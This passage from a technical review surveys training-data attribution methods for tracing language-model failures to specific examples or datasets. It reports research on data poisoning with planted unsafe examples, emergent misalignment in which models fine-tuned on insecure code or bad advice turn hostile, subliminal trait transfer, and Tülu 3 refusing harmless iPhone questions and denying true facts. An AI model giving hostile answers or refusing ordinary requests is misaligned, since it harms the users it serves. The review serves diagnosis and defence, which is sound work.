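| TrackStar | Uses only the finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

They also tried MAGIC on a model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens that were mostly about biology and related subjects. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This experiment is closer to what an engineer would do than the LDS test, although 10% of the data is much more than the equivalent of a single faulty line of code.

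The main drawback is the compute required. Each question needs its own backward pass, and Ilyas and Engstrom put the total at three to five times the compute used to train the model. For a four-hour fine-tuning run, that means 12 to 20 hours per question, or between 6 and 11 years for all 4,804 of Qwen2.5-7B's failures. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by running a weighted mixture of many questions through each pass and estimating the separate scores from a limited number of mixtures. Even so, an engineer would probably trace only a few representative failures.

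### Long runs and short windows

These results come from fairly short training runs, and two of the three language models were fine-tuned with only small added matrices. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether MAGIC also works while a model is learning a skill from nothing. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of half web text and half arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

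- worked examples, which set out a problem and its intermediate steps
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, which are never chained together
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English
- code traces, which write them as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the second kind. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main model, which has 152 million weights, eventually solved them all.

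MAGIC failed over a full run. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.45% per step, a number grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁹ over the 30,518 steps of the smaller model's run, and the usual 32-bit format can't hold anything above about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not usable numbers. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, every score became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. They retrained on only 12 subsets per seed, so these figures are imprecise, and neither differs reliably from zero.

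They then restarted training from saved checkpoints and scored only the next 100 steps. For the larger model, the LDS was 0.99 in three of these windows and 0.86 in the fourth, when the model was just beginning to solve test problems. They tried gradient similarity in two of that model's windows, and its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13. The LDS was much lower for longer windows. In one series with the smaller model, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400.

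It isn't obvious which result applies to a typical fine-tuning run. ProDa's 160,000 examples would take 1,250 steps per pass in batches of 128, well beyond the windows that worked. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, where small changes usually grow less, and MAGIC did well on fine-tuned models in tests by Ilyas and Engstrom and by Quirke and colleagues. An engineer could find out by retraining on a few dozen subsets, but 48 runs of four hours each would take eight days.

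*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why length matters. It studies a family of methods that also follow the training run but need less computation, and compares their scores with the effect of leaving an example out of one step and rerunning the rest. The methods approximate each step with a straight line, which introduces a small error. These errors are larger at higher learning rates and accumulate over the remaining steps.

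Deng and colleagues also found that existing methods assumed the simple update rule described earlier, whereas engineers almost always train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. Correcting this for a fine-tuned Llama model with about a billion weights raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At a higher rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Differences in rounding and hardware accounted for little of the error.

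### One run or many

MAGIC's scores did not carry over to other runs, even in the short windows where MAGIC predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues scored the data in blocks of 512 tokens. When they changed the seed, the correlation between the two rankings of the blocks was between 0.00 and 0.08. Changing the batch size or the optimiser gave similar results, and the top 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

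The families of data were far more consistent. In the first three windows of the larger model, worked examples and primitive facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks at two to three times their share of the data, while web text appeared at less than a quarter of its share. The same families were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so their blocks had large effects in both directions. This does not show that the families were helpful overall.

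To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted one family at a time and trained from the same checkpoint, with three seeds for each deletion:

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 144 |

Ranking the four families by their share of helpful blocks gave the same order as ranking them by how much deleting each one hurt performance. That would happen by chance one time in 24. Worked examples share the test's format, so they may help by giving practice with the layout as much as with arithmetic. Still, an engineer could act in the next run on the finding that the model depends on worked examples, but not on a finding that block 512 hurt the model.

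*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found a much smaller difference between individual and summed influence scores in models that make predictions from tables of data. Stability across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for the scores of single training tasks and 0.91 for the summed scores of tasks generated by the same process. Individual scores are therefore not always as unstable as they were in the arithmetic models. But *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods selected inconsistent sets of examples when only the order of the data changed.

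Some of this inconsistency comes from training itself rather than from errors in the methods. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true leave-one-out effect varies with the starting weights and the batches, as A's effect did in the one-weight model. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training, adds that researchers often confuse an example's effect on a particular finished model with its average effect across training runs on reshuffled data. An engineer investigating a model already in use may want to know the first effect, but they need to know the second to repair the data for the next model.

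Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds, but this could take a long time. If rankings from two seeds correlate at 0.08, a standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that two averages would each need about 46 seeds to correlate at 0.8. For a four-hour training run, one such average would take 23 to 38 days per question. This calculation is rough, and rankings from fine-tuned models may agree more closely across seeds than those from the arithmetic models did.

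An average over training runs can also miss examples that matter. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how removing an example changes the whole spread of results across runs. In one small test, they fitted curves to a set of points and found that removing one point shifted the average prediction for a certain input the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run.

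A method that predicts only a model's average score can miss training examples that cause intermittent failures. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when some internal score is above 0, and that over many runs the score is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 16% of runs will fail. If removing an example leaves the mean at 1 but halves the standard deviation, only about 2% will fail. The method would estimate that the example has no effect, although removing it prevents most of the failures.

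Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, differentiating through training converges to influence functions as training gets longer, even when the loss is not convex. This may explain why influence functions work at all in deep networks. Their demonstrations used small models, so it is uncertain how well the approach predicts failure rates in large ones.

### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

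LDS tests whether scores predict losses, but a programmer would also want to know whether the top-ranked examples are related to the failure. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training one model on a full dataset and another on the same data with every sentence they could find with a certain property removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences must have mattered for those questions, so a good method should rank them highly.

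Four of the properties were points of grammar, such as the match between "boy" and "himself" in "the boy hurt himself". The others were facts about the world. The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each question, the researchers took the ten sentences with the greatest influence on the right answer compared with a wrong one, and counted how many came from the removed set. With the largest model and the best method for each property, the shares were:

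- up to 86% for sentences like "there are few cars"
- up to 51% for two other points of grammar
- 30% for words like "himself"
- 35% for facts in a general collection of text, and 26% for facts in Wikipedia.

K-FAC was the best method for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared these methods with BM25, a keyword search from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found the "himself" sentences every time, matched the best influence method on one other point of grammar and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts partly because the test compared sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". These differ only in the country, so the comparison left BM25 with only the word "France" to search for. When the researchers ranked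 texts by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did substantially better.

The low figures for facts also depend on what counts as a hit. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, 19% mentioned both things in the fact, such as Paris and France. Another 66% mentioned only one, and these counted as misses. A sentence that mentions only Paris doesn't state that it is the capital of France, but it may still make the model more likely to produce the word "Paris" when a question calls for a city. Some high-ranking texts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

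The retrained models support this explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both things in a fact, along with many that named only one. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts tested, and the model trained without those sentences failed on 261 of them. It still knew the other 60% or so, perhaps from related facts, general patterns or sentences that the filter missed. A model therefore does not always learn a fact from the text that states it. The experiment used only one seed, so the model may have lost or kept some of the facts by chance.

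In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on documents about made-up functions and rules, so they knew which documents taught each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time, but with 50 documents per fact, it found only 45% of them. TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10%. Part of the decline may reflect the documents' real influence, because when 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them changes little. BM25 did well throughout, since the invented names were easy to search for.

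Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss function. The gradient of the standard loss for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident, in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. At *p* = 0.99, this factor is 0.01. The few words that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's score, which depends mostly on the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case, gradient similarity found all of them, up from 1%.

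Keyword search and influence scores can rank training examples differently even when they do equally well on a task. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found little agreement between the rankings from gradient-based methods and those from methods based on shared words. If a model repeats a wrong date, the engineer should probably start with a text search, which takes seconds and may find the mistake directly. But a search for words from the Fresnel question would not reveal why Qwen2.5-7B chose all four options when only three were right. If the model learned that habit from its training data, the examples responsible could be about any subject, and an influence method might find them.

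## How many training examples a failure depends on

An attribution method ranks training examples, but an engineer can't tell from the ranking how far down the list to go. If one example causes a failure, the engineer can correct that example, but if the failure depends on 5,000 examples, tracing it to any one of them is of little use.

### Measuring locality

A natural measure of locality is the size of the smallest set of training examples whose removal ends the failure:

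$$k(q) = \min\{\,|S| : \text{models trained on } D \setminus S \text{ usually answer } q \text{ correctly}\,\}$$

Here *D* is the training data, *q* is the failed question, and *D* ∖ *S* is the data left after the engineer removes the set *S*. "Usually" allows for differences between seeds. Fixing the failure may take fewer corrections than removals, because a corrected example also trains the model on the right answer.

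Researchers can't find *k* by testing every set of examples, because 160,000 examples form 12.8 billion pairs. Instead, they usually rank the examples by estimated influence, remove more and more from the top, and retrain to see whether the answer changes. The number removed when it changes is an upper limit on *k*, since removing a smaller set might also have changed the answer.

Lucia, Thung and colleagues (2012), in *Are Faults Localizable?*, provide a baseline from software. They examined 374 bugs in three Java programs, reading each repair by hand and ignoring changes unrelated to the bug, such as new indentation. Of these faults, 33% occupied a single line, 83% occupied at most ten lines, and 73% were in one file. The largest covered 957 lines. Lucia and colleagues concluded that many faults are not local, since two thirds involve more than one line. But ten lines is a tiny part of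 AspectJ, which supplied most of the bugs and has about 75,000 lines. The same share of 160,000 training examples would be about 21 examples.

A newer study, *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (Nashid, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in 835 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. Programmers had to edit at least two separate places to repair 372 of them (44.6%), and one repair needed edits in 47 places. Most repairs still stayed within a single file, and only 128 (about 15%) involved more than one.

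### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on travel guides, and it then gives the wrong opening year for a museum. There are at least four possible causes:

- One guide misprints the year.
- Two guides contain the same misprint, and either is enough to mislead the model.
- One guide says that the museum occupies the old town hall, and another says that the town hall opened in 1890. Both are right, but a model trained on both concludes that the museum opened in 1890.
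- No guide gives the year, and the original model didn't know it either.

We assume that the original model knew the year in the first three cases and that training involves no randomness. The leave-one-out effect is 1 if removing a guide ends the failure and 0 if it does not. The last column of the table gives a different measure. The engineer trains many models, each on a random half of the guides, and takes the failure rate of the models that saw a particular guide minus the failure rate of those that did not.

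| Cause | Smallest set to remove | Leave-one-out effect | Effect in random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misprint | 1 guide | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of a misprint | 2 guides | 0 for both | ½ for both |
| Two statements that mislead together | 1 guide (either) | 1 for both | ½ for both |
| A gap | no set works | 0 for every guide | 0 for every guide |

Leave-one-out gives every guide a score of zero whether the failure comes from two misprints or a gap. The random halves distinguish these causes because some models are trained on only one of the misprints. Every model trained on the first misprint fails, and so do half of the models trained without it, because those models are trained on the second. An engineer would still need the leave-one-out effects to distinguish two misprints from two statements that mislead together, which the random halves can't do, so telling all four causes apart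 would take both measures.

More copies make the problem worse. With five copies of the misprint, each copy's effect in random halves of the data drops to 1/16, because a copy matters only when the other four are absent. Joint causes can have copies too. If 50 guides mention the museum's move and another 50 mention the town hall's opening, all 100 have a leave-one-out effect of zero, and the engineer would have to remove all 50 of one kind to fix the failure.

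When several examples cause a failure together, the number of examples also doesn't show which of them, if any, is wrong. Removing either statement about the town hall would end the failure, but both are true, so it is better to add the museum's real opening year. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that, in small models, clean data can even make bad data more harmful.

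When a program lacked a check, Lucia and colleagues could mark a line or two near where it belonged. Shuffled training data has no such place for missing examples, so the useful measure of a gap is how many examples the engineer must add.

### Copies and near-copies in real models

Even an exact measurement of each example's effect would not solve the problem of copies. *LoRIF* (2026) describes measuring the effect of removing each of 50 passages from a small training set, which took 2,550 training runs with 50 seeds for each version of the data. If two of the passages had contained the same misprint, both could still have scored close to zero, because removing one would have left the other in the training set.

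Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of near-copies in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of about half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its original answer and with four copies of that answer that had one token changed.

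Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers to records with near-copies more closely, with an average word-overlap score of 0.36, against 0.07 for unique records. The models had learned the repeated answers better, but the measured effect was split among the copies.

Meeus and colleagues also found that the most influential example had, on average, nine times the influence of the next one for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. An engineer who finds several examples almost tied at the top of a ranking should therefore check whether they are near-copies of one another.

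Another approach is to estimate the effect of a group directly. The usual estimate adds up the influence of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \sum_{i \in S} I_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j \in S} m_i^{\top} H_q\, m_j$$

Here *I*ᵢ is the estimated change in the loss on the question when the engineer removes example *i* alone, *m*ᵢ is the estimated change in the weights from that removal, and *H*_q is the curvature of the loss on the question. If that loss curves upwards, the term for a pair of examples is positive when their weight changes point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Removing several similar harmful examples should therefore help less than the sum of their individual effects predicts. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues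 show that similar examples tend to be redundant when they have the same label and to reinforce each other when their labels differ.

The extra term made the estimates match retraining more closely on all six combinations of dataset and model tested, the largest of which used a small image network. It probably wouldn't expose the two misprints, though. If the model is almost certain of the wrong year, the year adds almost nothing to either guide's gradient, so the estimated moves and their product would be tiny.

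Searching the text for copies instead can miss some, because what counts as a copy depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English documents with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, a document and its translation pushed the weights in increasingly similar directions. A misprint in a German guide may therefore act as a second copy of an English one in a more capable model, and an English text search would miss it. Kazdan and colleagues did not test this by removing translations and retraining, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

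### Counting the removals

Early attempts to count how many training examples must be removed to change a prediction used simple models. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) worked with linear classifiers that sort texts into two groups, such as positive and negative reviews, in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. Their method used influence functions to choose a set of examples, updated the model as if the set were gone, and then looked for a smaller set within it.

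A classifier labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training review corrected the error. The two reviews had little in common except words such as "sex" and "drugs". Most predictions depended on many more examples. The method looked for a set of training examples whose removal would change a given prediction. It found one for between 9% and 99% of the test items, depending on the task and the way the classifier represented text, and the average set had 134 to 569 examples. Retraining without these sets changed most of the predictions. For one classifier of tweets, the method proposed a set for 90% of the test items, but removing it changed the prediction for only 68%.

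*Datamodels* (2022) reports similar counts for neural networks that classify small photographs. The researchers trained as many as 300,000 networks on random subsets of the data and fitted a formula that predicts how each training image affects the networks' output on a given test image. They used the formula to choose which images to remove, then retrained networks without those images to check. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image on average. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

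These experiments turned right answers into wrong ones, whereas debugging has to do the reverse. The counts measure how much data supports a correct answer, and a wrong answer may depend on much less or much more. Still, 250 images is 0.5% of the training set, which suggests that individual answers can depend on a small part of the data even when every example changes the same weights.

Changing the model's answer took fewer training examples when they were mislabelled than when they were removed. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough. Mislabelling an image trains the model toward the wrong answer instead of only removing evidence for the right one.

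The same difference appears in language models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether four models admit that a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses to admit ignorance made the models do so more often, and rewriting them as confident answers had the opposite effect. Both rewrites worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

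This suggests that correction needs fewer examples than removal, but it does not show that the original responses caused the behaviour, because hundreds of new responses admitting ignorance would affect what a model learns wherever the engineer put them in the training data.

### Planted faults in language models

Researchers often plant bad examples so that they know which ones are at fault. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. The three resulting models gave harmful responses to at least 99% of the test prompts, while models trained only on the clean data did so for 0.5% to 11%.

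The tracing method measures the model's internal state on the failed prompt and the change in that state needed to produce the response, then compares both with the same measurements for each training example. At least 96% of the 250 top-ranked examples were planted. A standard influence function put almost no planted examples in its top ten. A good method can therefore find the examples responsible for a failure, but this ranking doesn't show how many of them are needed to cause it. Perhaps 50 would have done as much damage as the whole set.

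*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a more direct test. The researchers added 66 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights. On a set of unsafe requests, 86% of the model's answers got the worst possible safety score, compared with 62% after training on the harmless examples alone. They then used a gradient-based method to choose 30 examples to remove, fewer than half the number they had added. Retraining without those 30 lowered the figure to 72%, which reversed more than half of the increase.

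Results on the other two sets of requests were less clear. With one set, removing 30 examples reduced the figure to 22.7%, well below the 32% for a model that had seen no unsafe examples. With the other, removing 30 examples chosen by a weaker method made the model less safe. Random variation in training probably explains part of both results, since the researchers averaged over repeated answers but not over repeated training runs.

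The same benchmark shows that even a false fact can depend on many examples. The researchers took facts that share an answer, such as "Microsoft", and replaced that answer with a wrong one, such as "Google", in half of the training examples. The 20 swaps averaged about 60 altered examples each. On held-out questions, the largest model gave the swapped answer 43.6% of the time and the right answer 37.2% of the time. It had apparently learned the swap from many false statements about other facts, while true statements made the swapped answer less likely.

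### Facts and reasoning

A question that needs reasoning may depend on the data in a different way from a question about a fact. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions on two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Then they checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer:

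| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. For the mathematical questions, the researchers also counted an answer if its steps appeared in separate documents. For many of the arithmetic questions, they found such steps elsewhere in the five million documents, but those documents had little estimated influence.

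Influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show a method. For 16 of the 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points, the smaller model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes. For the larger model, this was true of all 20. A document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on the others, while most factual questions relied on separate sets of documents.

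The evidence only partly supports the idea that facts depend on a few documents and reasoning on many. Single documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. But for the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly greater share of the total positive influence for mathematical questions. Ruis and colleagues say that this may be noise, or that a model may have to see a fact many times to remember it. The second explanation would fit the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, in which a model kept about 60% of its facts after the sentences that stated them were removed.

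These results are also uncertain because the five million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data and may not include the most important ones. In addition, the study relies on estimates of influence, which the researchers tested only for fine-tuning data, by removing examples and retraining the model.

For debugging, how widely documents are shared across questions may matter more than how many documents there are. Correcting a document about a museum should affect questions about that museum, while correcting the documents that teach slopes could change the answer to every question about slopes, including those the model already gets right.

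### Behaviour that spreads beyond its data

Some failures appear on questions that have nothing to do with the training examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions that didn't involve code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it by training on bad medical advice and other narrow sets of bad examples. Models did not change this way when the training prompts said the insecure code was for teaching.

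One possible explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters in pretraining, including something like an "evil" one, and strengthening that character is an easy way to predict bad advice of any kind. If so, every bad example pushes the model in much the same direction, and the failure doesn't depend on any particular one.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether some examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Then they asked it 44 questions on other matters, ten times each, and another model judged the answers. More than 95% of the original model's answers were acceptable. For each test of a removal, the researchers trained 12 models with different starting values and data orders:

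| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Only 5%, chosen to be most harmful | up to 60% |
| Only 5%, chosen to be least harmful | about 20% |

The examples clearly differ in influence, as their scores reflect, but removing the 1,180 most influential ones lowered the misalignment rate by only five percentage points. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Even the best choice of 5,605 examples to remove left about a fifth of the answers misaligned.

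This is the same problem as the two misprints, but on a much larger scale. A few hundred examples are enough to cause the failure, so the engineer must remove nearly all 5,900 to end it. The leave-one-out effect of each example would be close to zero.

The rankings were fairly stable across seeds, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but much less so across models. For the career advice, the rankings from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, so one model's most harmful examples could be among another's least harmful. An engineer who moves to a new base model would have to repeat the ranking.

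In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied training mixtures in which half of the examples were harmless. They measured each example's effect on a pattern of activity inside the model associated with "evil" responses, because ordinary influence functions often pick out texts that merely share words with the answer. They then removed the top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a language model score the result for evil from 0 to 100.

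Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the score in every test, and the new method did better than ordinary influence functions. On insecure code, training on the full mixture gave a score of only about 1. Training on a highly ranked subset raised the score to about ten times that, probably because the harmless half of the full mixture had diluted the effect.

They also tried filtering real conversations from the OpenAssistant collection, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. The best filter measured how strongly each example activated the "evil" pattern, and it was about 20 times faster than the influence methods. Training on the 5% of examples that it rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. But the filter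 discarded 95% of the data, so this result does not show that a few conversations caused the increase in the evil score.

### Traits with no visible source

An engineer can read examples of bad advice and see what is wrong with them, but in subliminal learning, reading the examples does not reveal the problem. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that broke a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The trait generally did not pass between models that started from different weights.

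None of the number lists contains an error to correct, but the cause of the transfer may be concentrated in a few tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) compared what models with different favourite animals would have written. The models would have chosen the same token at most positions. The paper calls the tokens at the few remaining positions divergence tokens, and leaving them out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

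The failure therefore depends on a fairly small share of the tokens, but these are scattered across many examples. Finding them requires the model that wrote the data and a guess about which trait it might have passed on. Disrupting the signal may be easier than locating it. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

### Which failures are local

A failure is most likely to be local when it concerns one specific claim that few examples support, or when the model was close to giving the other answer. The direct evidence comes mostly from classifiers, since the language-model experiments removed fixed numbers or shares of examples and did not look for the smallest set. Repeated mistakes are local in a looser sense, because the engineer can repair them together after finding all the copies. However, scoring examples one at a time may miss them.

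Weak reasoning, broad changes in conduct, and traits passed on through lists of numbers usually don't depend on just a few training examples. When a failure comes from a gap in the training data, there are no examples to remove, but adding a few may be enough to fill the gap.

The bad-advice experiment suggests a quick way to check for a widespread cause before starting a search. The engineer fine-tunes the original model on a random 5% of the data, which takes about 12 minutes if the full run takes four hours. If the original model passed the test but the new models fail it in several such runs, the cause is probably spread throughout the data, and searching for a few bad examples is unlikely to help. If the new models pass, the cause may be rare, or it may need more training to take effect.

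## Tracing failures to datasets and processing steps

When a failure depends on thousands of training examples, an engineer may still find what those examples have in common. Engineers usually assemble training data from many datasets, each with its own purpose and cleaning programs. If a program lets through advertisements, the engineer can correct it without knowing which advertisement did the most harm. Findings about larger groups of data may also be more repeatable. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the families of data that mattered were the same across runs with different seeds, but the blocks that mattered were not.

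Four projects published in 2026 tried to trace failures to datasets or processing steps. They differ in the causes they identified, and even more in how well they established them.

### Unintended patterns in fine-tuning data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant by training it on separate datasets for coding, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and so on. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) argues that each of these "chunks" also teaches unintended habits. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset happen to be formally worded, the model may learn to answer formally worded prompts with code.

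They found mistakes of this sort in commercial models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Small changes to the question could prevent the mistake. In 20 tries of each question, Haiku always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Is (2+5)=7?"

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so Murray and colleagues traced failures in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its developers released all of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. The tracing tool, TURF, first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every response, such as "provides code examples". It sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.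 It then traces a failure in four steps:

1. One language model describes the failing response without knowing what was wrong with it, and a second picks the descriptions that best account for the failure. (A single model that knew the rule tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions".)
2. TURF finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are closest in meaning to a chosen description.
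3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster of prompt features appears.
4. It compares these counts for the features of the failing prompt. The feature with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In one case, a user asked the model to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 matches, prompts that mentioned a programming concept scored 847, those that mentioned Python scored 312, and those in Korean scored 3. TURF therefore flagged the mention of a programming concept as the suspected trigger for the code.

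The method resembles the Ochiai ranking, with prompt features in place of lines of code. The Ochiai formula lowers a line's score if passing tests also ran it, but TURF doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the rest of the data. A feature that most prompts share, such as being in English, could get a high count for almost any behaviour. TURF finds a correlation in the training data without examining the model's weights, so someone still has to check whether the model learned it.

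### What TURF found in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. TURF gave formal vocabulary a count of 831 out of 1,000. This case also included a check on how common the feature was elsewhere. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

A very small dataset can have a similar effect. Only 220 training examples, about one in 4,300, teach Tülu 3 who made it, yet the model sometimes claims that Ai2 also made other companies' models.

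In another case, about 250 training examples pair questions about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with responses that deny the claim. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The denials in the examples are correct, so proofreading them would not reveal the fault, which is that the data had too few questions of the same form about real inventions.

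Some failures can be traced without a special tool. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples of refusals to give technical details about that phone.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, triggers Tülu 3's use of sympy, a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes makes up the module's output. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and about 65% of the responses use sympy. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, increased the model's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy. This is good evidence that LaTeX triggers the behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the model learned it from this dataset.

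### Retraining without the suspected cause

For two of the patterns, Murray and colleagues changed the training data and trained new models. In the first experiment, they varied the number of denials of false inventions and the number of correct answers to questions about real ones. Removing denials or adding correct answers made the models less likely to deny true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so they largely kept the behaviour that the denials were meant to teach.

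The 250 examples were only part of the cause. They belong to coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that trains the model to push back when a user is wrong. Leaving out the rest of coconot lowered the background rate at which models denied true facts. An engineer who looked only for the examples most like the failed question could therefore have missed part of the cause.

The second experiment concerned Tülu 3's harmless habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show this pattern, and the phrase appears in 93% of the responses to such problems. When the researchers removed the phrase from the training data, the models never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the mixture affected how often the models used it.

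The examples involved in this failure make up more than a tenth of the data, so the failure is far from local if we measure locality by the number of examples. But an engineer could fix it with one text replacement.

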